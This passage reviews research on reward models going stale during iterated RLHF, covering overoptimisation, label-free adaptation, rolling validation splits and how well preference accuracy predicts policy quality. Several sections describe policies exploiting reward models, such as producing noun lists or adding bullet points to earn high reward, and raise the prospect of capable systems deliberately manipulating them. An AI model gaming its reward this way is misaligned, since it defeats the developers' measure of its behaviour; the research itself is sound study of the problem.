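The reward model was trained on 50,000 comparisons and then frozen. The policy generated pairs of responses, the reward model labelled them, and the policy learned from the labels through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Accuracy was measured during training as the share of new pairs from the current policy, excluding ties, on which the reward model agreed with the true reward. It fell on most tasks, especially Word Collector and Math Expressions, and at some points was about 50%, no better than guessing.

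Labels from the true reward are always consistent, so a perfect reward model would score 100% throughout. With human labels, harder comparisons can lower even a perfect model's accuracy, but that effect can't explain the fall here. Some of the fall probably happens without any dramatic exploit. Once all the policy's answers have the features that the reward model detects, they differ only in ways it can't measure.

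The shift was also more extreme than in ordinary chat. When asked to create a time-tracking app, one policy in the Unique Nouns task produced a list that began "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police" and earned a high reward. A reward model trained on normal answers has no similar examples in its training data.

Singhal and colleagues then updated the reward model during training. They started with 1,600 comparisons and added a few at a time, such as two for every 32 policy training examples in Word Collector. The reward models' accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes rose, although none received more than 5,600 comparisons in total. On a more realistic chat task with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model, updating helped earlier in training, but the gain was smaller.

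Fresh labels also led to better policies. In Word Collector, a policy trained on 50,000 comparisons from the frozen reward model reached a final reward of 7.8. A policy trained directly on 4,000 fresh comparisons, after the same 1,600 initial ones, reached 16.2.

A few new labels can remove the worst errors. In a follow-up experiment on responses from early in training, five extra comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns and from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation. Fifty comparisons did no better than five. An accuracy of 57% is still poor, and each test used only 250 pairs, so the 95% interval around a single accuracy is about ±6 points.

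Researchers have since generally shifted from fixed reward models to ones that change together with the policy, according to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026). A validation score can then go out of date because the reward model has changed as well as the policy, which may happen within a few hundred steps. Frequent updates also don't guarantee stable training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates updates to the two models using simulated choices. In its experiments, earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches, and the proposed algorithm needed an extra adjustment, an "affirmative nudge", to perform well.

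Reward models do not always fall further behind as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which a language model judged a smaller model's answers, and the reward was the judge's estimated probability that the answer was correct. An answer key showed which of the 25,600 responses were actually correct. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of growing exploitation. This is good evidence that a calibrated judge can remain reliable through some policy change. But the answers were checkable, and the optimisation pressure on the judge was probably mild. The run was short, and 57% of the groups of eight responses were all right or all wrong, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from them.

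### Adapting to current responses without labels

New responses are much easier to collect than new labels, so a method that needs no new labels would be attractive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes one called DIAL, which trains a reward model on old labelled comparisons and new unlabelled responses. The model has two outputs. One gives the reward and learns from the old labels. The other, called the critic, estimates how far apart the old and new responses lie in the model's internal representation. Training alternates between improving the critic and changing the representation to shrink that distance. If this works, good new responses end up near good old ones and receive similar scores.

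Their RLHF experiment used 227 prompts that test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. A larger language model judged whether the policy complied or refused correctly, and this judgment served as the true reward. After each pass of PPO, they sampled one response per prompt from the current policy and adapted the reward model to those responses. Across three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a frozen reward model and ended higher on the evaluation data. They did not report the reward model's accuracy during these runs, so the results don't show how far either reward model had fallen behind.

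Their other tests measure the reward models directly. Averaged over nine combinations of topic and language, adaptation from English to Korean, Thai or Chinese raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as training on labelled examples in the target language. But when the old data consisted of short fragments of arguments and the new data of whole student essays, adaptation raised the rank correlation with human scores only from 0.51 to 0.56, while training on labelled essays gave 0.86. Adaptation therefore seems to work when the responses change on the surface, but to fall well short of training on labelled data when judging the new responses requires something that judging the old ones did not.

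Wu and Choudhury also prove that the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets. The proof does not account for preferences that reverse between the sets. In the earlier word-count example, matching the representations of short and long answers could lead the model to apply the old rule to exactly the responses where it is wrong, and without labels, training would not reveal the mistake. The researchers acknowledge a related danger, that the model may match the two sets through a shortcut without learning the concept they share.

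### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues also used their RL curve to predict what iteration would achieve. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance $d$, with a new reward model each time. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

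Going from one round to $k$ at a fixed distance therefore adds $\beta d \log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when the rounds became too short, and they did not test its assumptions.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, they added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps against a new proxy reward model. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model.

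Iteration helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at distances beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, with the policy restarted from the fine-tuned checkpoint each time, the score stayed positive at those distances for every method of combining the data. Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, although it came closer to the pooled-data results when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

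Pooling comparisons across rounds adds both more data and newer data. By the fourth round, the pooled set held comparisons on 4,000 instructions, while the other methods still trained on the equivalent of 1,000. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 comparisons were too few to train a useful reward model, so quantity may explain much of pooling's advantage. Newer data also seems to help, because training on only the newest 1,000 gave far better results in round four than training on the same amount did in round one. That result rests on four seeds, and no run used 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would have separated the effect of quantity from that of newer data.

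Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned checkpoint in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's start and end gave steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimised seeds did not recover. A reward model failure that goes undetected in round one can therefore harm later policies if each round builds on the previous one.

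For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose. The shrinking gains resemble the $\log k$ prediction, but this may be a coincidence, because the prediction assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped, and the runs that did so performed worst.

### Disagreement that averages hide

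Researchers usually track overoptimisation by comparing the average scores from the proxy and gold reward models. Wolf and colleagues object that averages reveal little about the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. They instead compare the full score distributions, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescale each model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policies are better. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the rescaled gold scores of two randomly chosen responses, and $b$ and $b'$ the rescaled proxy scores. Then

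$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-(u-v)^2/2\ell^2}$$

The function $k$ is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\ell$. The first two terms measure how closely each model's scores cluster, and the third measures how closely the two sets of scores match. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical.

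Suppose the gold model scores half of the responses −1 and half +1, while the proxy scores 90% of them −1/3 and the other 10% +3. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and variance 1, but with $\ell = 1$ the squared MMD between them is about 0.28. The proxy scores a small group of responses far above the rest, which the gold model does not do, and optimisation would push the policy towards that group.

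In the experiments with pooled data and restarted policies, the two averages moved closer together over the rounds. But within each round, the MMD first fell and then rose again at high KL divergence, most steeply in round one. The rise began after the policy had come close to the responses in the reward model's training data and then moved past them. This pattern would be expected if the reward model's comparisons were going stale, and it continued in later rounds, when the averages looked much better.

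A low MMD is weaker evidence than a high one. MMD doesn't measure whether the two models give the same response the same score, so a proxy that gave the right scores to the wrong responses would appear to match perfectly. In the fourth round, reward models trained only on the newest comparisons had consistently low MMD, yet they led to lower gold scores than reward models trained on pooled data. The method also needs a true score for every response, which human comparisons don't provide, so developers can't apply it directly to an ordinary preference dataset.

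### Small models and a simulated judge

The small proxies in these experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both found less overoptimisation with larger reward models, and a proxy with 70 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy against human labels fell by seven points between their initial models and their RLHF policies, much less than a fall to chance.

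Using a simulated judge has the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, and a proxy that shares the gold model's mistakes looks safer than it is. Because the size of these opposing effects is unknown, we cannot use the experiments to predict how fast accuracy should fall on a real project.

Gao and colleagues also used small policies, of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores with both. This suggests that a larger policy does not automatically exploit a reward model more, but they tested only those two sizes, and neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. They expected that more capable systems might do so, and cautioned that their curves could then no longer hold.

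## How well preference accuracy predicts the trained policy

Fresh comparisons can show how accurate a reward model is on current responses, but a developer choosing between reward models needs to know which will produce the better policy. If accuracy predicts this poorly, even a brand-new test set will lead to poor choices.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported an early reason to doubt that held-out loss predicts how the policy will turn out. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on responses to the same 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed, and the models ended with slightly different losses on held-out pairs. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimise under best-of-N sampling, while others with lower losses did. We can't conclude much about validation loss in general from five nearly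 identical models. But developers often choose between candidates whose held-out losses are this close, and here the differences didn't help predict which models would overoptimise.

### Accuracy and policy quality across many reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this question directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. (This is a different team from the one that ran the human-evaluator experiment mentioned earlier.) They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 public comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served as the true reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 pairings. These pairings require only ten policies per optimisation method, one trained against each reward model. Each policy is the standard of comparison when its own reward model counts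 as the true reward, and a proxy-trained policy when another model does.

For each pairing they calculated how much of the possible gain the proxy delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from training on the proxy reward and on the true reward with identical settings. If training on the true reward raises $J$ by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. Wen and colleagues use this ratio to estimate regret, although a higher ratio means less regret.

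The study measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs. It optimised on the benchmark's 2,733 distinct prompts, using best-of-N with 1,280 samples and PPO without a KL penalty.

| Agreement between accuracy and share of gain kept | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate model's policy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

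The Spearman correlation is 1 when ranking the reward models by accuracy also ranks their policies by quality, and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The last row is closer to the decision a developer makes. Its value would be 1 if the most accurate of the nine reward models always gave the best policy and 0.5 if it always gave the second best, while picking at random would average about 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is much better than guessing, but it often misses the best reward model. Reward models with similar accuracy also led to policies of quite different quality.

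These correlations are noisy. Wen and colleagues' main result for PPO with no KL penalty is a Spearman correlation of 0.610, but their comparison of KL penalties lists 0.484 for the same setting and reward models, and they did not explain the discrepancy. Differences of about 0.1 between their PPO figures probably mean little.

Reversing labels at random may also make accuracy look more useful than it is. A reward model trained on noisier labels is worse on nearly every kind of response, so almost any test set will show the difference. But reward models from successive rounds of RLHF differ mainly in which responses they were trained on. Wen and colleagues tested a closer case by training ten reward models on progressively larger portions of the data. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well for these models than for reward models of different sizes. They suggest this was because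 the ten models were too similar in accuracy to tell apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap between best-of-N and PPO on ordinary tasks. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them real questions to chatbots, and mainly tests whether a reward model scores the one correct response above three others. For best-of-N, the researchers drew 16 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter policy on seven standard tests and kept the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the test results.

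With PPO, developers could use the benchmark to identify bad reward models but not to rank good ones. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training against suitable reward models raised that average to about 60, although those models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were built on a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself. They reported each run's best intermediate checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still look good in their results.

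Best-of-N is easier to predict because it only chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy. It moves 1.8 nats from that policy with 16 samples and 6.2 nats with 1,280. PPO without a KL penalty can move much further, producing responses unlike any in the test set. Accuracy therefore predicts best when the held-out set is least likely to be out of date, so the weaker PPO results are the relevant ones for iterated RLHF.

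### Which test pairs predict best

If staleness is the problem, test pairs sampled from the policy itself should predict the outcome of its training better than pairs from other models. Wen and colleagues tested this by building test sets from one model's responses at a time and recalculating the Spearman correlations, and they got an awkward result.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
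|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mixture | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B, the model they optimised | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

Responses from the model to be optimised gave the worst predictions for best-of-N. They gave the best predictions for PPO, but their lead over responses from Qwen2-7B was only about as large as the variation between repeated samples. Wen and colleagues conclude that one may not need to sample from the model one plans to optimise.

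This result is weaker evidence about stale test sets than it seems, because these responses probably came from Llama-3-8B before optimisation. Wen and colleagues label the set with the starting model's name and describe no test set sampled from an optimised policy. Each method would also have produced ten optimised policies, one for each reward model, but the comparison has only one Llama-3-8B set. So they probably compared the starting policy with other chat models of similar size. Whether responses sampled after optimisation predict better remains open.

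The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N contained a middling response and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good response and a middling one. They attribute this difference to PPO pushing the policy further up the ranking, which makes the reward model's judgement of good responses more important.

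This gives some reason to expect samples from an optimised policy to be useful, since more of them should rank highly. But the ranking used the true reward. A response that exploits the reward model gets a high score from it despite having a low true reward, so it would have ranked among the poor responses, alongside ordinary bad answers that any reward model can reject. To find exploits, developers have to select responses by the reward model's score, as some on-policy audits do.

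In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, the source of the test responses mattered a great deal. They trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with labels from a gold reward model. The reward models differed only in the proportion of prompts whose training pairs came from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses.

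| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer with only UltraFeedback pairs for testing would choose the last reward model, even though it is the least accurate on the responses it has to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

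The two experiments are compatible. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed in how noisy their labels were. Label noise affects all responses, so it hardly mattered whose responses were in the test. Razin and colleagues' reward models differed in whose responses they were trained on, so the choice of test responses could reverse their ranking. Iterated RLHF resembles the second case because each round adds comparisons from a new policy.

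The choice of test prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts policy quality. As Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with rewritten ones, accuracy predicted PPO results less well. Under best-of-N, policy quality on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and at most 0.34 with accuracy on other subjects. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15, perhaps because training on all the prompts at once lets one subject affect another.

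Testing reward models on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with the trained policy's performance only from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, and the extra responses gave no significant advantage when Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed. Calibration error had almost no correlation with the policy's performance (0.06 for PPO), so it is little help in choosing a reward model.

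### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy counts only which response gets the higher score, while policy training also depends on how much higher. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

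The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled responses. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to generate, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

Suppose a prompt has a good response A, a mediocre response B and a nonsensical response C. The policy produces A and B about equally often, and C once in a million samples. Three reward models score the three responses as follows.

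| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Flat | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| Flawed | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The flat model ranks every pair correctly but uses nearly its whole score range to separate C from the others, and the policy almost never produces C. In the simplest policy, which has one adjustable number per response, the odds of A over B grow at a rate proportional to the gap between their scores. Reaching any given share of A therefore takes 50 times as long with the flat model as with the spread one. The flawed model incorrectly scores nonsense above a mediocre answer, but training with it shifts the policy toward A twice as fast as training with the spread model.

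A KL penalty puts the flat model at a further disadvantage. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential tilt described earlier multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.02/0.1} \approx 1.2$, so the policy would choose A only 55% of the time, however long it trained. With the spread model, it would almost always choose A. Multiplying all of the flat model's scores by 50 would fix both problems, so variances are comparable only between reward models on the same scale. Razin and colleagues rescaled their reward models before comparing them.

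The paper also proves a general lower limit on the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This limit is proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. It applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the gradient cannot recover quickly because the higher derivatives are small too. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

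One test of the idea used a reward model made by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. This model had 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained reward models. The policy's true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with one of the five models even raised true reward more than training with the original true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. The advantage doesn't last, because longer training can lead to overoptimisation.

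After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. An average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. These figures are from six reward models, including the squeezed one, which Razin and colleagues built to separate accuracy from variance. They note that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

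High reward variance doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking was right for all of them.

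In iterated RLHF, every round has a new policy, so a reward model that clearly separated the responses of round 1 may give almost equal scores to those of round 4. Developers can measure reward variance without labels by sampling a few responses per prompt from the current policy and scoring them with the reward model. If the variance is low, training is likely to be slow, but this check cannot detect wrong scores.

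Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the gaps doesn't affect it. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, and best-of-N with the flat model in the example would pick A over B every time. This is another reason accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO.

### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

Slow training is a milder failure than overoptimisation, and accuracy can miss that as well. Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would imply in the earlier case of independent, normally distributed errors, where the true reward falls short of the scores but never declines. If $a$ is the accuracy and $d$ the share of the apparent gain that is real, their equations reduce to

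$$d = \sin^2\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

At 67% accuracy, a quarter of the apparent gain would be real. At 75%, half would be real, and at 83%, three quarters. A developer could then use accuracy to work out exactly how far to discount the reward model's scores.

Not all the measured results fit the curve. When one of the ten reward models served as the ground truth, the true score hardly dropped under heavy best-of-N optimisation, but with another it declined noticeably for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar.

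*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) reports a sharper contrast between two generative reward models, which write an assessment before naming the better response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy on three public benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train an 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions, and in both runs the reward rose steadily. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, while the quality of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

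The written assessments suggest one reason, which is that a judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In an example from the paper, a user whose presentation went badly receives one sympathetic reply and one clinical reply. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but does so because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgements can earn reward by adding bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and count how many of the correct verdicts relied on reasons different from those in the reference.

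| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct for the wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct for the wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A reward model can be scored by the share of all pairs on which it gives both the right verdict and the right reason. This score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

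The contrast between accuracy and the stricter score depends heavily on one policy, the one trained with RRM-32B, which collapsed. The correlations are consistent with a sample of seven policies that includes it. Among the other six, the published scores give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy was thus a fair guide to those six but failed on the collapse, which a developer most needs to catch.

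The stricter score has weaknesses too. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the others matched, and a model's written explanation may not be what determined its verdict. The score also can't be used on reward models that return only a number. Still, the test pairs came from fixed public datasets, so an old test set can contain evidence of a dangerous flaw that the accuracy figure does not reveal.

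Training a judge for accuracy alone can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its HelpSteer3 accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40% to 47%. The same training raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with that judge did not improve, averaging 57.6 instead of 58.1.

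A similar mismatch appears in mathematics, where a verifier decides whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 168 human-labelled answers, then used three of the verifiers to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are complex expressions. Before training, the policy averaged 13.3 across the paper's tests.

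| Verifier | Agreement with people | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (fixed rules) | 6% | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (small fine-tuned model) | 83% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large language model) | 95% | 31.8 |

The verifier with 83% agreement made the policy worse than no training at all, and worse than the one with 6%. The test set partly explains this mismatch. It contains only answers on which math-verify and a strong language model had disagreed, so it greatly understates how often math-verify is right on ordinary answers. About one in six of the answers that general-verifier accepted in the test were wrong, and a policy may learn to produce more of those. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained on problems with mostly numerical answers, all three verifiers gave similar results, between 28.7 and 30.5.

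Aggarwal and colleagues also tried the reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It raised a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's average on five mathematics competitions only from 35.2 to 36.0. The policy reached 38.8 when it judged its own answers, and 41.9 with a 32-billion-parameter language model as the judge. Training that judge on responses sampled from the policy added about 1.5 points, bringing the average to 43.4. The leaderboard model was smaller than the best judge, gave scores without reasoning, and came from a different model family than the policy, so its poor result has several possible causes. They also report that judges trained on other models' responses struggled to give the policy accurate guidance.

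## Rolling validation: a new test split in every round

Old test pairs can give the wrong ranking of reward models because they come from a policy that developers have since replaced. Rolling validation sets aside part of each round's comparisons as a new test split. Developers also keep the earlier splits, so they can score every reward model on responses from every round.

### Setting up the splits

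Developers should pick the test pairs as soon as the labels arrive, before filtering the data or training on it, and they should split by prompt, not by pair. A prompt often appears in several pairs, sometimes with a response in common. If some of those pairs go into the training set and others into the test set, the reward model will have learned something about the test pairs, and its test score will be too high. In multi-turn data, a whole conversation has to go into the same set, because the prompt at turn five contains the first four turns.

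Prompts also recur in later rounds. A hash function, which always turns the same text into the same number, can assign each prompt to the same side of the split every time, so that a test prompt from round 1 doesn't end up in the training data of round 4. The test pairs must never be used for training. This is easy to get wrong when every reward model trains on all the data so far, because redrawing the split each round moves old test pairs into training.

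*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this practice at Meta. Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches and held out 1,000 from each for testing. The batches grew from about 5,600 comparisons to about 249,000, so the test share fell from 18% to 0.4%. The smaller share did not reduce precision, which depends on the number of test pairs. At the helpfulness reward model's 63% accuracy, 1,000 pairs give an interval of about ±3 points.

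### Reading the table

After a few rounds, the scores form a table with one row per reward model and one column per batch. Entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy of the reward model from round $i$ on the test split from round $j$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed this grid in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* for models that learn one task after another. Entries to the right of the diagonal show accuracy on data that arrived after training. Diagonal entries show each reward model's accuracy on the test split of the newest batch it trained on. Entries to the left of the diagonal reveal forgetting if a later reward model scores lower on an old batch than an earlier one did.

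Two averages condense the grid after $T$ rounds:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big), \qquad \text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\big(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\big)$$

Backward transfer is negative when the last model has forgotten old batches. Forward transfer measures how much more accurate each model is on the next batch than an untrained model, whose accuracy $b_i$ is about 50% for preference pairs.

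Nie and colleagues published a full table for their social chat model, covering four batches from late 2024. They trained each reward model on all the data up to its date. In static annotation, people read an existing conversation and compared candidates for the next reply. The figures are percentages, with the diagonal in bold.

| Static pairs: reward model | 23 Sept | 18 Oct | 18 Nov | 29 Dec | All data |
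|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | **72.5** | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| October | 71.5 | **72.1** | 55.7 | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | **72.5** | 61.9 | 72.0 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | **74.2** | 74.6 |

In interactive annotation, people chatted with the character themselves and compared two replies at each turn.

| Interactive pairs: reward model | 23 Sept | 18 Oct | 18 Nov | 29 Dec | All data |
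|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | **60.8** | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| October | 63.4 | **64.4** | 51.0 | 52.1 | 62.7 |
| November | 64.5 | 62.4 | **62.8** | 54.6 | 63.2 |
| December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | **66.9** | 65.0 |

The September reward model picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of static pairs from its own batch, but in 57.2% of those from the October batch, collected less than a month later. On interactive pairs, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Retraining restored the accuracy each time. A reward model trained on October data reached 72.1% on the October static pairs.

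Forward transfer works out to 8.3 points for static pairs and 2.0 for interactive ones. On the same three batches, reward models that had trained on them beat guessing by 22.9 and 14.7 points. A reward model one batch out of date kept about a third of that lead on static pairs and about an eighth on interactive pairs. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the dynamic nature of live conversations. In these conversations, a new policy changes the prompts as well as the responses.

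Backward transfer is slightly positive, at 2.0 and 1.4 points, so there was no general forgetting. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because every later reward model was also trained on the earlier batches. Backward transfer would be more informative for a team that trains only on its newest comparisons.

The last column shows how averages can mislead. In late December, the November reward model scored 72.0% on all the data but 61.9% on the newest pairs. Pooling the test splits into one growing set gives a figure similar to the overall score, because old pairs increasingly outnumber new ones.

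### How much of the drop comes from the policy?

The table may not measure how fast a reward model goes stale as the policy moves. If the policy drifted a little further each month, the September reward model should have done worse on each successive batch. Its accuracy instead dropped 15 points at once and then stayed level, at 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%. This may be only because accuracy can't fall much further when it is already close to 50%. But the same pattern would also appear if each batch had peculiarities that a reward model could learn only by training on that batch.

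Leakage would produce such peculiarities. Nie and colleagues do not describe how they held out the test pairs for this table, or how many there were. They say they kept conversations for offline evaluation separate from training conversations, but they say this about a different test, the win rate of one chat model against another. If other pairs from the same conversations were in the training data, the scores on the diagonal would be too high, and the drop to the right of the diagonal would look larger than it was. If the test splits were as small as 1,000 pairs, differences of one or two points between rows would also mean little, although the large drops would still be meaningful.

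Several things besides the policy changed between batches:

- The annotation questions evolved as new features and failures appeared, although the team tried to keep the guidelines consistent.
- Some responses came from a pool of policies and others from prompts that told a model to rewrite a reply. A batch was therefore not a plain sample from the deployed model, and a reward model could have learned to recognise the rewrites.
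- The app began to generate images on request in a version released on 11 September, and without a request in the version of 30 September, between the first two batches.
- The team collected extra pairs to correct a bias towards English replies to Hindi prompts.

The prompts also changed, because they came from recent user traffic. In a live test, training the policy on prompts from the latest version's traffic increased engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from earlier versions.

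The drop matters whatever its cause, because a reward model that can't judge December's comparisons is a poor guide in December. But the cause affects the choice of remedy. A new policy calls for new responses, while a new feature or guideline may call for new instructions to annotators. Developers can tell these cases apart only if they record, for every pair, which model produced each response, when the label was made and under which guidelines.

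*HPSv3++* (2026) gives a second example, from image generation. A reward model trained on images from earlier generators agreed with people on 77.6% of its own test pairs. On pairs from Qwen-Image, a newer generator, it agreed on 67.2% when people judged visual quality and 67.4% when they judged faithfulness to the prompt. Further training on Qwen-Image pairs raised these figures to 74.7% and 79.8% and lowered agreement on the old set by about one point. The new splits held 5,720 and 4,465 pairs, so sampling error can't explain the initial gap. But the change of generator may not explain all of it either, because the old labels recorded one overall preference, and the new pairs all compare two images from the same generator, which are probably closer in quality than images from different ones.

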